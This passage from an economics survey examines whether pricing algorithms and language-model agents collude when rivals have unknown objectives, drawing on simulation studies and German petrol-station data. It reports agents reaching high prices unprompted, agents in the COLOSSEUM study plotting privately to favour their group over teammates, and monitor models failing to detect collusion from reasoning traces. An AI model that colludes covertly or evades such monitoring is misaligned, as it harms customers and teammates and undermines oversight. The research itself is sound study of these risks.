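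*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* examines programs that must adapt to a new opponent within a limited number of interactions. The opponent may follow a different policy from the training partner, and it may also have a different cost or product quality, which changes its objective. Some policies learned through Q-learning colluded robustly with opponents that best-responded to them. Policies learned through upper confidence bound methods colluded with their training partners, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them. This fits the earlier finding that upper confidence bound programs may never learn what undercutting would earn.

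Collusion can therefore survive a new partner. But a best-responding partner is a favourable one for a program that punishes undercutting, because its strategy already accounts for the punishment. An unfamiliar program from another supplier would have to learn about the punishment by undercutting and triggering it.

### Partners with unequal costs

Partners can also differ from the start of training. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) varied the rival's objective by giving two Q-learning programs different unit costs. The programs chose how much to sell, and the market price was 91 minus the total quantity. Both had a unit cost of 19 in the first version, while in the most unequal version one had a cost of 1 and the other 37. Competitive output was 48 units in every version, but the programs together sold about 40, so they held back output whether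 or not their costs were equal.

With equal costs, the agents earned a joint profit of about 1,275, compared with 1,152 under competition and 1,296 under a monopoly, so they captured 85 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. In the most unequal version, they earned around 1,800, the same as under competition, while a monopoly would have earned 2,025. On this measure, a large difference in costs eliminates the gain from collusion.

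Martin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that asymmetric markets are relatively more collusive than symmetric ones. They compare total output with what a monopolist would sell, and by that standard the programs with unequal costs restricted output more than enough. But a monopolist would also close the high-cost firm and make everything at the lower cost. Two separate firms could do this only if one compensated the other, which the model doesn't allow. The unequal pair restricted output, but the high-cost firm still made too much of it, so customers paid more than under competition while the firms together earned no more.

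The programs' profits came close to a rule from bargaining theory called equal relative gains, under which each firm earns the same multiple of its disagreement profit, the profit it would get if the firms failed to cooperate. Which firm gains more depends on how disagreement profit is defined. If it is the profit under competition, both firms gain the same percentage over competition. In the version that best fits total profits, it is the most a firm could earn while its rival produced the experiment's maximum of 45 units.

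Suppose the costs are 10 and 28. Against a rival producing 45 units, the low-cost firm could earn 324 and the high-cost firm 81, so under the rule, the low-cost firm gets four times as much profit as the other. The highest profits in that ratio are about 1,144 and 286. Under competition, the firms would earn 1,089 and 225, so the low-cost firm gains 5 per cent over competition and the high-cost firm 27 per cent. Martin and colleagues say that the results of Calvano and colleagues show the same tendency in price competition, where the less efficient firm gained more relative to the competitive outcome.

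They also say that, whatever the firms' costs, both earned significantly more than under competition. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the most unequal version, where joint profit was no higher than under competition, so at least one firm gained nothing.

Two checks suggest that the programs had learned to deter cheating. Programs without memory ended up close to the competitive outcome, and in more than 60 per cent of runs neither firm could gain from a single best-response deviation followed by a return to its usual strategy. The second check can miss longer plans that would be profitable, as the audit of Q-learning programs in the previous section showed.

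People seem to find it harder to collude in this setting. In a 2019 experiment by Fischer and Normann, which Martin and colleagues built on, participants with unequal costs could not sustain collusion unless they could communicate. The programs colluded without communicating, but they had trained together for a very long time, and neither firm's costs ever changed. Programs can therefore learn to collude with a partner whose objective differs from their own, but the experiment with programs didn't test whether one used to a partner with equal costs could collude with a new partner whose costs were lower.

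### When only one seller can see demand

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) varied the rival's information but kept the objectives the same. Two Q-learning programs sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and the cheaper seller makes every sale. In each period demand is equally likely to be low (a slump) or high (a boom), and a monopolist would charge 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. Ye compared pairs in which both programs, neither program, or only one program could see current demand before setting a price. The table gives each program's average profit under the most common pricing pattern.

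| | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both see demand** | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| **Only one sees demand** | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| **Neither sees demand** | 7.02 | 3.63 |

Informing only one of the programs, rather than both, lowers profits by 4.2 per cent when they are patient and by 43.2 per cent when they are less patient. In the less patient case, profit fell to 1.92. Each program would earn about 1.88 if both always charged 0.5, the lowest price at which either could make money, so the pair was hardly colluding.

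The difference comes from how the informed program uses its information. Undercutting gains a firm more in a boom. If both firms charge 3, each earns 4.5 in a slump and 10.5 in a boom, and a firm that slightly undercuts its rival can nearly double either figure. The profit it loses later is the same on average either way. Patient programs most often dealt with this by charging the same price whatever the demand, much like the rigid price that suits firms with private costs. An uninformed partner can take part because the informed program's price doesn't depend on information the partner lacks.

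At a discount factor of 0.76, a fixed high price would fail because undercutting it during a boom would be too profitable. Two informed programs most often avoided this problem by charging about 2.1 in a slump and only 1.05 in a boom. This arrangement fails if one program is uninformed, because when the informed program lowers its price for a boom, the uninformed one responds as it would to an undercut and lowers its own price. The informed program also ends up charging a fixed price, but a low one.

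The informed pair's prices at 0.76 may not have depended on punishment. When Ye forced one program to cut its price, the cut was profitable about 55 per cent of the time. At 0.96, the smallest possible cut was profitable only 17 per cent of the time in a slump and 31 per cent in a boom. The 43 per cent loss is therefore a loss of high prices, and at most part of it is a loss of collusion in the narrow sense.

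The small loss at 0.96 may also depend on the programs' limited memory. In the main experiment, they remembered last period's prices but not last period's demand. When Ye let them remember both, most sessions ended with higher prices in booms than in slumps, and the fixed price almost disappeared. An uninformed partner would again face price changes whose cause it could not observe.

The profits also turn the choice of software into a game between the firms. Each does best to install demand forecasting if its rival has it and to go without if its rival doesn't. (Ye describes forecasting by both firms as the better of the two equilibria, but the profits are higher when neither forecasts.) At a discount factor of 0.76, a firm that gives its rival a probability q of forecasting earns more by forecasting too if

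3.38q + 1.92(1 − q) ≥ 1.92q + 3.63(1 − q),

which requires q to be at least 0.54. The programs hold no beliefs about each other, but their owners would need to form one before choosing a program.

### Programs that model their rivals

A program that could work out why its rival had lowered its price might avoid some of these price wars. Suppose an informed rival charges a low price in every boom and cheats in one slump out of 20. Half the weeks are booms, so it charges a low price in 52.5 per cent of weeks, and fewer than 5 per cent of those low prices are cheating. An uninformed seller that knew these figures would do well to ignore a single low price.

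The rival could then exploit this tolerance by undercutting in every slump and pretending it was a boom. A seller that has been undercut in this market sells nothing, so it can't use its own sales to check. It could catch the rival only by counting how often the rival charges a low price. A mostly honest rival that cheats occasionally would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of charging a low price ten weeks in a row. A program that remembers one week of prices can't detect such a run.

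Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, studied programs with longer memories that learn from a rival's behaviour. As a first test, they let two ordinary Q-learning programs learn to charge high prices, then permanently fixed the price of one just above the competitive level. The other lowered its price too little and lost most of its customers. A rival built to win market share might put a Q-learning program in the same position.

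In a second test, Grondin and colleagues varied how quickly one program stopped exploring and held that rate constant for the other, while the objectives and information stayed the same. The program that explored for longer earned more, because it was still learning after its partner's behaviour had stopped changing. They conclude that the high prices in earlier simulations depended heavily on giving both programs identical settings. Firms could ensure identical settings by agreeing on them or buying the same trained program, but American regulators have argued that existing competition law covers both practices.

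They then replaced one of the programs with a newcomer that used a neural network and could use information from the last ten periods. It began with 4,000 observations of the market at the usual prices. As it set its own prices, it also kept its 400 most recent observations, and it relied on these more heavily whenever its average profit fell below a threshold.

The newcomer's behaviour depended on the objective Grondin and colleagues gave it. It quickly learned to exploit the incumbent's fixed strategy when it maximised only its own profit, but quickly reached an outcome that was good for both when its reward also gave weight to the incumbent's market share. In a further test, the incumbent temporarily dropped its price to just above the competitive level. The profit-only newcomer cut its own price at once and adapted again when the incumbent returned to its old strategy.

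These results count against the idea that modelling a rival is enough to stabilise collusion. As the earlier audit showed, there is usually a more profitable way to play against a trained Q-learning program, and a newcomer that learns its rival's behaviour can find it. The newcomer might still avoid exploiting the incumbent, because the incumbent's owner would see profits fall and might replace the program. The owner would have no reason to react if the newcomer raised profits for both firms. Grondin and colleagues cite work by Rocher and others on this possibility, in which one firm raises everyone's profits by steering its competitors' algorithms, without any agreement.

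The newcomer learned how the incumbent behaves, but not what its objective is. This matters most for situations missing from the data. The 4,000 initial observations came almost entirely from the incumbent's usual prices, where an incumbent that would retaliate for months looks the same as one that would never react. If the newcomer had the information that the incumbent maximizes only long-run profit, it could predict retaliation before trying a price cut. Otherwise it has to experiment, and its first cut may start a price war or show that the incumbent doesn't retaliate. Accurate inference of the objective would therefore tend to preserve high prices that rest on a credible threat and undermine those that have lasted only because nobody tested them.

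In these experiments, only one side at a time modelled the other, whose strategy stayed fixed or changed on the experimenters' schedule. If both sides model each other, each model goes out of date as the other program adapts. *Algorithmic collusion* lists the difficulty of understanding other algorithms among the obstacles to cooperation, partly because the programs' beliefs about each other's beliefs must be consistent. It adds that researchers in the field often seem to treat such understanding as trivial.

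### Training for unknown partners

Researchers who train agents to work in teams also want them to cooperate with strangers, a problem they call zero-shot coordination. Agents that trained separately must succeed at their first meeting, without further learning. The usual test, cross-play, compares how well an agent does with partners from other training runs to how well it does with its own training partner. A large gap means the agent has learned a private convention.

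Suppose two booksellers can share their customers under any of ten equally good rotas. Each earns 3 if both follow the same rota and 1 if they follow different ones. If both instead charge the publisher's list price, each earns 2.7. Programs that train as a pair will settle on one of the rotas and earn 3. If one of them then meets a program that settled on a rota the same way in a different pair, the chance of a match is one in ten, and it can expect to earn only 1.2.

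One remedy is to relabel the interchangeable options at random during training, separately for each agent. An agent trained this way can't rely on "rota 4" referring to the same option for its partner, so it learns to charge the list price, which relabelling doesn't change. Another is to train each agent with many varied partners, so that it learns responses that work with most of them.

Both methods suggest that programs are most likely to collude with strangers in simple ways, such as by holding a fixed price at a round number rather than by using a system of debts or a punishment of exactly five weeks. Giving programs fewer strategies to choose from could have a similar effect, since it leaves them fewer private conventions to learn.

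But zero-shot coordination was designed for teams whose members share a reward. Each bookseller would rather undercut a cooperative stranger than cooperate with it, so a program that coordinates with any partner can be exploited. Relabelling also works best if both sides' developers use it, which might itself require an agreement between competitors.

To adapt training with varied partners to sellers, a supplier could randomly draw each partner's costs, patience and weight on market share, hide them from the program, and see whether high prices still emerged. This would directly test collusion under lasting uncertainty about objectives. None of the experiments above does so, because Martin and colleagues kept each pair's costs fixed throughout training, and Ye's uninformed program lacked information about demand while its partner's objective stayed the same.

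Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* comes somewhat closer by adding random costs to Timo Klein's model, in which two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices. Under moderate uncertainty, the programs settled on either a steady price or a cycle in which they gradually undercut each other before prices jumped back up. Under greater uncertainty, only price wars remained, although profits stayed above the competitive level. However, changing costs are more like a temporary incentive to undercut than a lasting private objective.

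If suppliers did train programs against partners with hidden objectives, the mix of partners would act much like a prior. A program trained mostly against impatient partners would learn to keep its price low with strangers, while one trained mostly against patient partners would learn to risk a high price. Two suppliers that chose different mixes would in effect give their programs different priors, and the programs could then fail to collude even if both suppliers were patient and wanted only profit.

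## How do language-model agents behave when rivals may want something different?

A bookseller who does not want to wait for a program to learn can use a large language model to set prices. The model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets, and a sentence in its instructions sets its objective. An experimenter can therefore quickly give two sellers different objectives, or choose what to tell each about the other's.

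Later experiments build on one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who placed GPT-4 agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had designed for Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. As Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents played for 300 periods with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent prices and their own short notes. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and judging by their notes, one reason was fear of a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

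### What each agent knows about the other

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same market to test whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. Their agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. By their description, the instructions give each agent its role, unit cost, discount factor and the aim of maximising discounted profit. The agent also sees its own last plan and up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits. None of this information describes the rival's objective.

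Lee prints the instructions for a similar experiment word for word. They tell each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and give the number of firms, the cost and the permitted prices. They don't mention the other firms' aims, or that a different model might be running those firms.

These agents are equally uncertain about their rivals' objectives in every condition. When one seller becomes impatient and prices fall, the cause is the difference in objectives, since neither seller was told about the other before or after the change. No experiment appears to have compared language-model agents that are told their rival's objective with agents that aren't, which would isolate the effect of uncertainty.

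The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without being told to. But when both sellers run on the same model, each could assume that its rival reasons the same way and happen to be right.

### Giving one seller a different aim

Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods each, and ended a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods in a row. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient agents had one of 0.

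The table gives the reported average prices. The last column converts each price into the profit gain used for the Q-learning experiments, assuming both sellers charge the average price. On this scale, 0 per cent is competition and 100 per cent is monopoly.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price | Profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both impatient** | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 22% | 91% |
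| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| **Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices** | 1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| **Both patient, one large and one small model** | 1.78 | 21% | 86% |

An impatient rival roughly halves the price rise, which Keppo and colleagues take as support for the theory. But their model predicts a larger drop. The sellers in it play grim trigger, under which collusion requires both to be patient, so a single impatient seller should bring the price all the way down to 1.47.

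A simpler mechanism would explain why it stops at 1.62. Suppose the patient seller keeps its price at 1.65. A rival that cares only about this period's profit then does best at about 1.55, because cutting to the competitive price of 1.47 would win more customers but lose too much on each sale. The patient seller earns about 6 per cent more than it would under competition, and the impatient one about 34 per cent more. Few other fixed prices would earn the patient seller more. The two sellers' average price is 1.60, which is 9 per cent above the competitive level.

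In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. The match may be partly luck, but it means that most of the 10 per cent rise could have happened without any threat of punishment. A seller can lead in this way without knowing its rival's objective, as long as it sees that the rival's price has stopped some way above the competitive price.

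By contrast, when two patient sellers both charge 1.80, either could raise its profit that period by about 11 per cent by dropping to 1.61. They may hold back because they expect retaliation, or they may never have tried a lower price. Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by whether prices settle and how high they are, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A seller that cannot see its rival's prices

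To explain the effect of unequal data, Keppo and colleagues extend their model so that a seller detects undercutting only with probability ρ. With the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, undercutting gains 1 now and costs 2 in every later period, but only if the other seller notices. The required discount factor therefore rises from 1/3 to

1/(1 + 2ρ).

If the rival detects half of all cheating, the threshold discount factor is 1/2. The agents' actual discount factor is 0.95, and sellers this patient can sustain collusion in this example as long as the rival detects at least about 3 per cent of cheating.

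The uninformed seller still saw its own sales, which fall when its rival undercuts it. Since nothing else in the market varied, an agent that had worked out how customers respond to prices could have deduced its rival's price exactly.

In the run described, the uninformed seller chose 1.60 at the start and stayed there. The informed seller tried 1.65 to test whether its rival would follow. When the rival didn't, the informed seller began testing lower prices and ended at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply to a fixed price of 1.60. The uninformed seller had inadvertently become a price leader, and the informed seller had no reason to expect its rival to follow a further increase.

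### When an instruction is not an objective

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times, and reported the same qualitative pattern. The pattern does hold for prices. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, a patient and an impatient agent charged 36 per cent more, and two agents with unequal data charged 42 per cent more.

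The pattern reverses when measured by profit. The two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and lost so many customers that their profit gain was only about 14 per cent. The patient and impatient pair averaged 2.00, which would give a profit gain of about 96 per cent if both agents charged it. For the pair with unequal data, the figure would be about 83 per cent. For these agents, a difference in patience or information brought the price closer to the monopoly price.

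The two impatient GPT-5-mini agents, which were told to ignore the future, charged 1.05 on average, almost exactly their unit cost. They weren't maximising current profit, because an agent doing so against a rival charging 1.05 would charge about 1.33 and earn more than three times as much.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper based on experiments with a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model, found the same kind of gap. Agents told to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average. Agents told to maximise demand charged 1.84, although they should have cut their prices as far as they could. Those told to minimise profit charged 1.28 and still made a small profit.

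Writing a different objective into a rival's instructions may not give it that objective, which complicates any test of whether collusion survives a rival with other aims. The DeepSeek agents in Keppo and colleagues' study passed a basic check, since two impatient ones settled at the competitive price, but the GPT-5-mini agents failed it. The same problem limits what a seller could learn from reading its rival's instructions.

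### More sellers

The average price rose to 2.00 with three patient agents, and was 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent, and conclude that sustained collusion does not emerge among five agents. But they measure all three rises from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added, because more sellers compete harder. Lee gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and solving the same equations gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

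| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Rise as reported | Rise above own benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

The corrected figures still fall with more than three sellers, but four agents do about as well as two, and five remain well above the competitive level. Three agents reached the monopoly price for a market of three almost exactly. The figure for five is probably too low, because their prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues used the lowest price that any agent charged in the last period.

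### A rival that learns differently

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language-model agent with a Q-learning program that had learned to price against another Q-learner. The lowest price in the final period was 2 per cent above the competitive level when they froze the program's strategy and 8 per cent above it when the program kept learning. Prices never settled in either case. In one run, the language model held its price steady and wrote that it wanted to "foster cooperation", while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices.

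They conclude that the two kinds of agent can't read each other's signals. That may be so, but the obstacle may instead have been that the rivals were unfamiliar. In the earlier experiments, Q-learners also lost their high prices when rematched with unfamiliar Q-learners, and took tens of thousands of periods to recover them. A test of 1,000 periods is too short to distinguish these explanations.

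The 8 per cent is also slightly more than the 7 per cent for sellers with unequal data, so a customer would pay much the same in either case. Keppo and colleagues still rate collusion as low in the first case and medium in the second. Their ratings depend partly on whether prices settle.

### Four different models in one market

Lee varied the models instead of the instructions. Four firms competed in each market. An agent ran each firm, using the cheapest model from one of four developers: Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, GPT from OpenAI, or DeepSeek. Lee set the models' reasoning to the lowest level available and ran each of the eleven model combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. Every agent saw all firms' past prices. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

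| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **4 Claude** | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| **4 Gemini** | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| **4 DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| **4 GPT** | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 Claude** | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| **2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 GPT** | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
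| **2 Claude, 2 GPT** | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| **2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek** | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Profits depended on which models were present, and mixing models did not by itself lower them. Profits averaged 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in unmixed ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, until most of the agents stopped changing them. Because Gemini started and stopped highest, a market with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a higher price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm earned less than half of what it would have made under competition.

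Lee's evidence for the effects of particular mixtures is modest. After he corrects for testing seven mixtures, only the market with one firm of each kind differs significantly from its unmixed counterparts, and only on one of his two tests. The effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

The stable high prices don't appear to depend on firms punishing rivals that undercut them. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms cut their own prices in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms 18 per cent. Yet a firm that dropped from the monopoly price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period as long as its three rivals didn't change their prices. Most of the undercuts Lee observed were probably much smaller, and a big one might provoke a stronger response. Still, there might be little to deter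 a newcomer from undercutting if it wanted market share or looked harder for profit.

Other firms earned more from the high price than the firms that held it up. When two Gemini firms shared a market with two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Gemini. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek always earned more than the other model, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned less than whichever model it faced. Lee says the same order held with one firm running each model, but in his figures for that market Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

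GPT behaved most like a rival with a different objective, even though it had the same instructions as the other models. Its written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. Having two GPT firms among the four kept prices from settling in almost every market. This did not necessarily benefit customers. Four GPT firms drifted to an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price. Two GPT firms and two Gemini firms averaged the monopoly price, although their prices settled in only one run of 20.

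### Why the studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues call collusion among language models fragile when the sellers differ. Lee finds that differences as such don't reduce collusion, and cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each study varied between agents. Keppo and colleagues got their large reductions by giving copies of one model different instructions or information, whereas Lee gave different models the same instructions and information. When Keppo and colleagues also varied the model, pairing a large DeepSeek model with a small one, the price barely changed either.

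The studies also differ in what they measure and when they end a run. Lee's four GPT firms would be the most collusive in his experiment if judged by price, at 97 per cent above the competitive level, but they earn less profit than competing firms would. Keppo and colleagues stop a run once the sellers' prices have stayed close together, even if both prices are still moving. Lee decided against stopping early because a pilot had shown that it would cut off late price changes more often for some models than for others.

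Lee and Keppo and colleagues even use the word "leader" differently. Keppo and colleagues say the large model led when paired with a small one, because it set a steady price early and wrote constantly about avoiding price wars. But the large model ended up charging 1.75 while the small one charged about 1.80, so by Lee's account the large model would be the follower, and the one that collected more of the profit.

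Neither study supports a general rule about the number of sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' study, four copies of DeepSeek-R1 reached 1.63. In Lee's market, with the same demand and costs, four copies of the cheap DeepSeek model reached 1.51, while four copies of Claude reached 1.91. The choice of model made at least as much difference as adding a seller.

### Noise, and instructions not to collude

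High opening prices can't account for all of these results. The position paper started its agents within five cents of the competitive price, to see whether they would stay there. Over 300 periods and 20 runs, pairs charged an average price of 1.67, with a profit gain of 44 per cent.

It also reports that adding noise did not prevent collusion and, if anything, made it worse, though this was a side check and the main experiments leave noise out. The result counts against the idea that high prices depend on an unusually tidy simulation. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty over objectives, because noise can leave both sellers' objectives unchanged. Also, the rare temptation described earlier unravels grim trigger because each seller reasons about what the other may have seen, and collusion between agents that don't reason this way would not unravel by that process.

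An instruction not to collude had opposite effects in two studies. In the position paper, it raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and cut the profit gain from 44 to 19 per cent, leaving both sellers and customers worse off. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price further, to 2.07. Keppo and colleagues found that a similar instruction to GPT-5-mini lowered most pairs' prices to about 1.04, almost to cost. In the position paper, a newer model, GPT-5.4, also responded better to such instructions than the small DeepSeek model did, so the studies' results probably differ because of the models used.

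A seller also can't see how its rival's model responds to a ban on collusion. A competitor whose lawyers have forbidden collusion may charge the lowest prices in the market or some of the highest, depending on which model it bought.

### How much do the agents think about each other?

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models write down reasons for their prices. Most of the passages that Keppo and colleagues quote are about what the rival will do next. An impatient agent plans to price slightly below its opponent if the opponent raises its price, and a patient one keeps its price at 1.65 to avoid a price war with a seller that has been charging around 1.60. The passages contain much less reasoning about what the rival believes. None of these studies measures how many levels of "she thinks that he thinks" a model can follow, or whether models that follow more levels price differently.

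The reported prices would not require many levels of reasoning about rivals. A price leader only has to notice that its rival has stopped cutting prices, and the GPT firms in Lee's markets did little more than keep their prices near the others'. The belief thresholds for collusion derived earlier apply to an agent that considers how likely its rival is to cooperate, but an agent that holds its price steady out of habit can reach the same price without considering this.

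The agents' assumptions about unfamiliar rivals may come from the wording of their instructions. The position paper rewrote the pricing task as a symbolic maths problem, without its usual economic vocabulary. The average price rose to 2.83, and the sellers earned far less than they would have under competition. With the ordinary wording, the model can draw on what it has read about how sellers behave, presumably including that they want profit. That would act like a prior about the rival's objective, although nobody chose it and it may be wrong for a particular rival.

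The position paper changed the agents' behaviour by intervening on their internals, to test whether an agent's beliefs can be read directly from its written reasoning.

1. It recorded ten runs, then replayed short stretches from every period many times to estimate how profitable the future looked from there.
2. It picked out the 50 moments after which prospects had moved most towards collusion and the 50 after which they had moved most towards competition.
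3. From the difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups, it built a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers that can be added to that activity while the model writes.

Adding the vector in one direction brought the average price to 1.49, almost the competitive level, with a profit gain of about 1 per cent. Adding it in the other direction raised the profit gain to 78 per cent. Another model read the agents' reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 per cent throughout. A panel of seven different models did no better.

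So two agents can write much the same thing about their rivals but charge very different prices. An experiment that asked agents what they thought their rival wanted would still need to test whether changing that answer changed the price they charged.

### Agents that plan to collude and then don't

In all of these markets, the agents could communicate only through prices. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a private channel and checks whether their actions match what they say there. The agents work as a team on tasks such as assigning software tickets or moving patients between hospitals, but some may put their own group's interests first.

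Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent's objective with a weight λ, the Greek letter lambda:

(1 − λ) × value to the whole team + λ × value to the group.

Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the group, and another is worth 7 to the team and 6 to the group. An agent with λ = 0 prefers the first plan, and an agent with λ above 3/7 prefers the second. It is useful to distinguish the λ implied by an agent's instructions from the λ implied by its behaviour. The same gap between instructions and behaviour appeared when GPT-5-mini agents told to maximise current profit sold at cost.

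Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. In one condition, two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions received a private channel. In 11 of the 19 models, this pair did better relative to its teammates than in a control without the channel. That isn't strong evidence, since about half of the models would show some increase by chance. The model that judged the conversations rated them as clearly more collusive in only two models. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the channel gave the pair both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and that they cannot fully separate the two effects.

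In a second condition, the pair was told to maximise its joint reward. Now 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage over their teammates, and in 15 the conversation looked clearly more collusive. But models whose conversations looked more collusive did not tend to gain more; across models, the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.14).

Some agents agreed on a plan to benefit themselves but often chose actions that didn't carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and suggest that the agents may coordinate badly or that the plan may not be feasible. In the hospital task, a group that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually got what it wanted, while a group of ordinary departments often could not, because few of their available actions made any difference. In the software task, some colluders spoiled their own plan by all choosing the same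 ticket, the one that was best for each of them.

Unlike the booksellers, these agents had good reason to think that their partners wanted the same thing, because they had the same instructions to favour the group and could talk privately. Some still failed to collude, because they couldn't agree on who should do what or had no move that would help.

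## What do deployed pricing systems and agents show?

Researchers studying a real market usually see only prices. They have to infer which sellers use pricing software, and can only guess what that software is meant to maximise. In an experiment, the researcher writes each agent's instructions and can look up its objective.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Drivers and rival stations can see the prices on websites, phone apps and navigation systems. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

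There is no public list of the stations that bought the software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe the method in a summary of the same title.

1. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to changes in crude oil prices and in the local weather.
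2. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the clearest break.
3. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading if better-run stations were more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station had adopted it from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's head office may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, and its decision to do so should not depend on how good any one station's manager is.

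The estimates changed as the study developed. Assad and colleagues (2021), an earlier version, used three measures instead of four.

| | 2021 version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stations counted as adopters** | about 30% | about 20% |
| **Average rise in an adopter's margin** | 9% | 15% |
| **Rise where every local rival adopted** | 38% | almost 40% |

The last row covers markets with two stations in the 2021 version and two or three in the final one. A 2020 working paper by Assad put the rise at 28 per cent, a figure that Bichler and colleagues still quote. In the 2021 version, the 38 per cent rise equalled 3.2 cents a litre, which implies a margin of about 8.4 cents without the software.

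When only one of two local stations adopted a pricing algorithm, the average margin did not change. It also did not change significantly for adopters with no competitor in their postcode. A monopolist should also profit from better demand forecasts, so forecasting alone is unlikely to explain the rise in margins, and weaker competition is a better explanation.

### Why the rise took a year

In the 2021 version, margins started to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. The data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for the many stations that adopted in mid-2017.

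Where both stations had adopted pricing software, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

A faster response can make collusion possible even if neither firm learns anything about the other's objective. Suppose two firms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a weekly discount factor of 1/2. To collude, each needs a confidence of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ) that the other will cooperate, where δ is the discount factor per period. If the firms can react to undercutting only after a week, δ is 1/2 and the required confidence is 50 per cent. If they can react after a day, δ is the seventh root of 1/2, or about 0.906, and the required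 confidence falls to about 5 per cent.

But the software lets a station change prices faster as soon as it is switched on, so speed alone doesn't explain a delay of a year. The programs may have spent that time learning, as the simulated ones did. The managers may also have been learning, for example by seeing rivals match every price cut and then letting the software charge more. The software's developers say most adopters let it run without human intervention, which favours the first explanation, but the developers have an interest in saying so.

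Neither explanation requires anyone to have worked out the other station's objectives. Those objectives are also relatively easy to infer in petrol retail, because stations sell much the same fuel and wholesale prices are observable. The study is therefore good evidence that deployed software can weaken competition, but weak evidence about whether collusion survives real uncertainty about objectives.

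### When rivals buy from the same supplier

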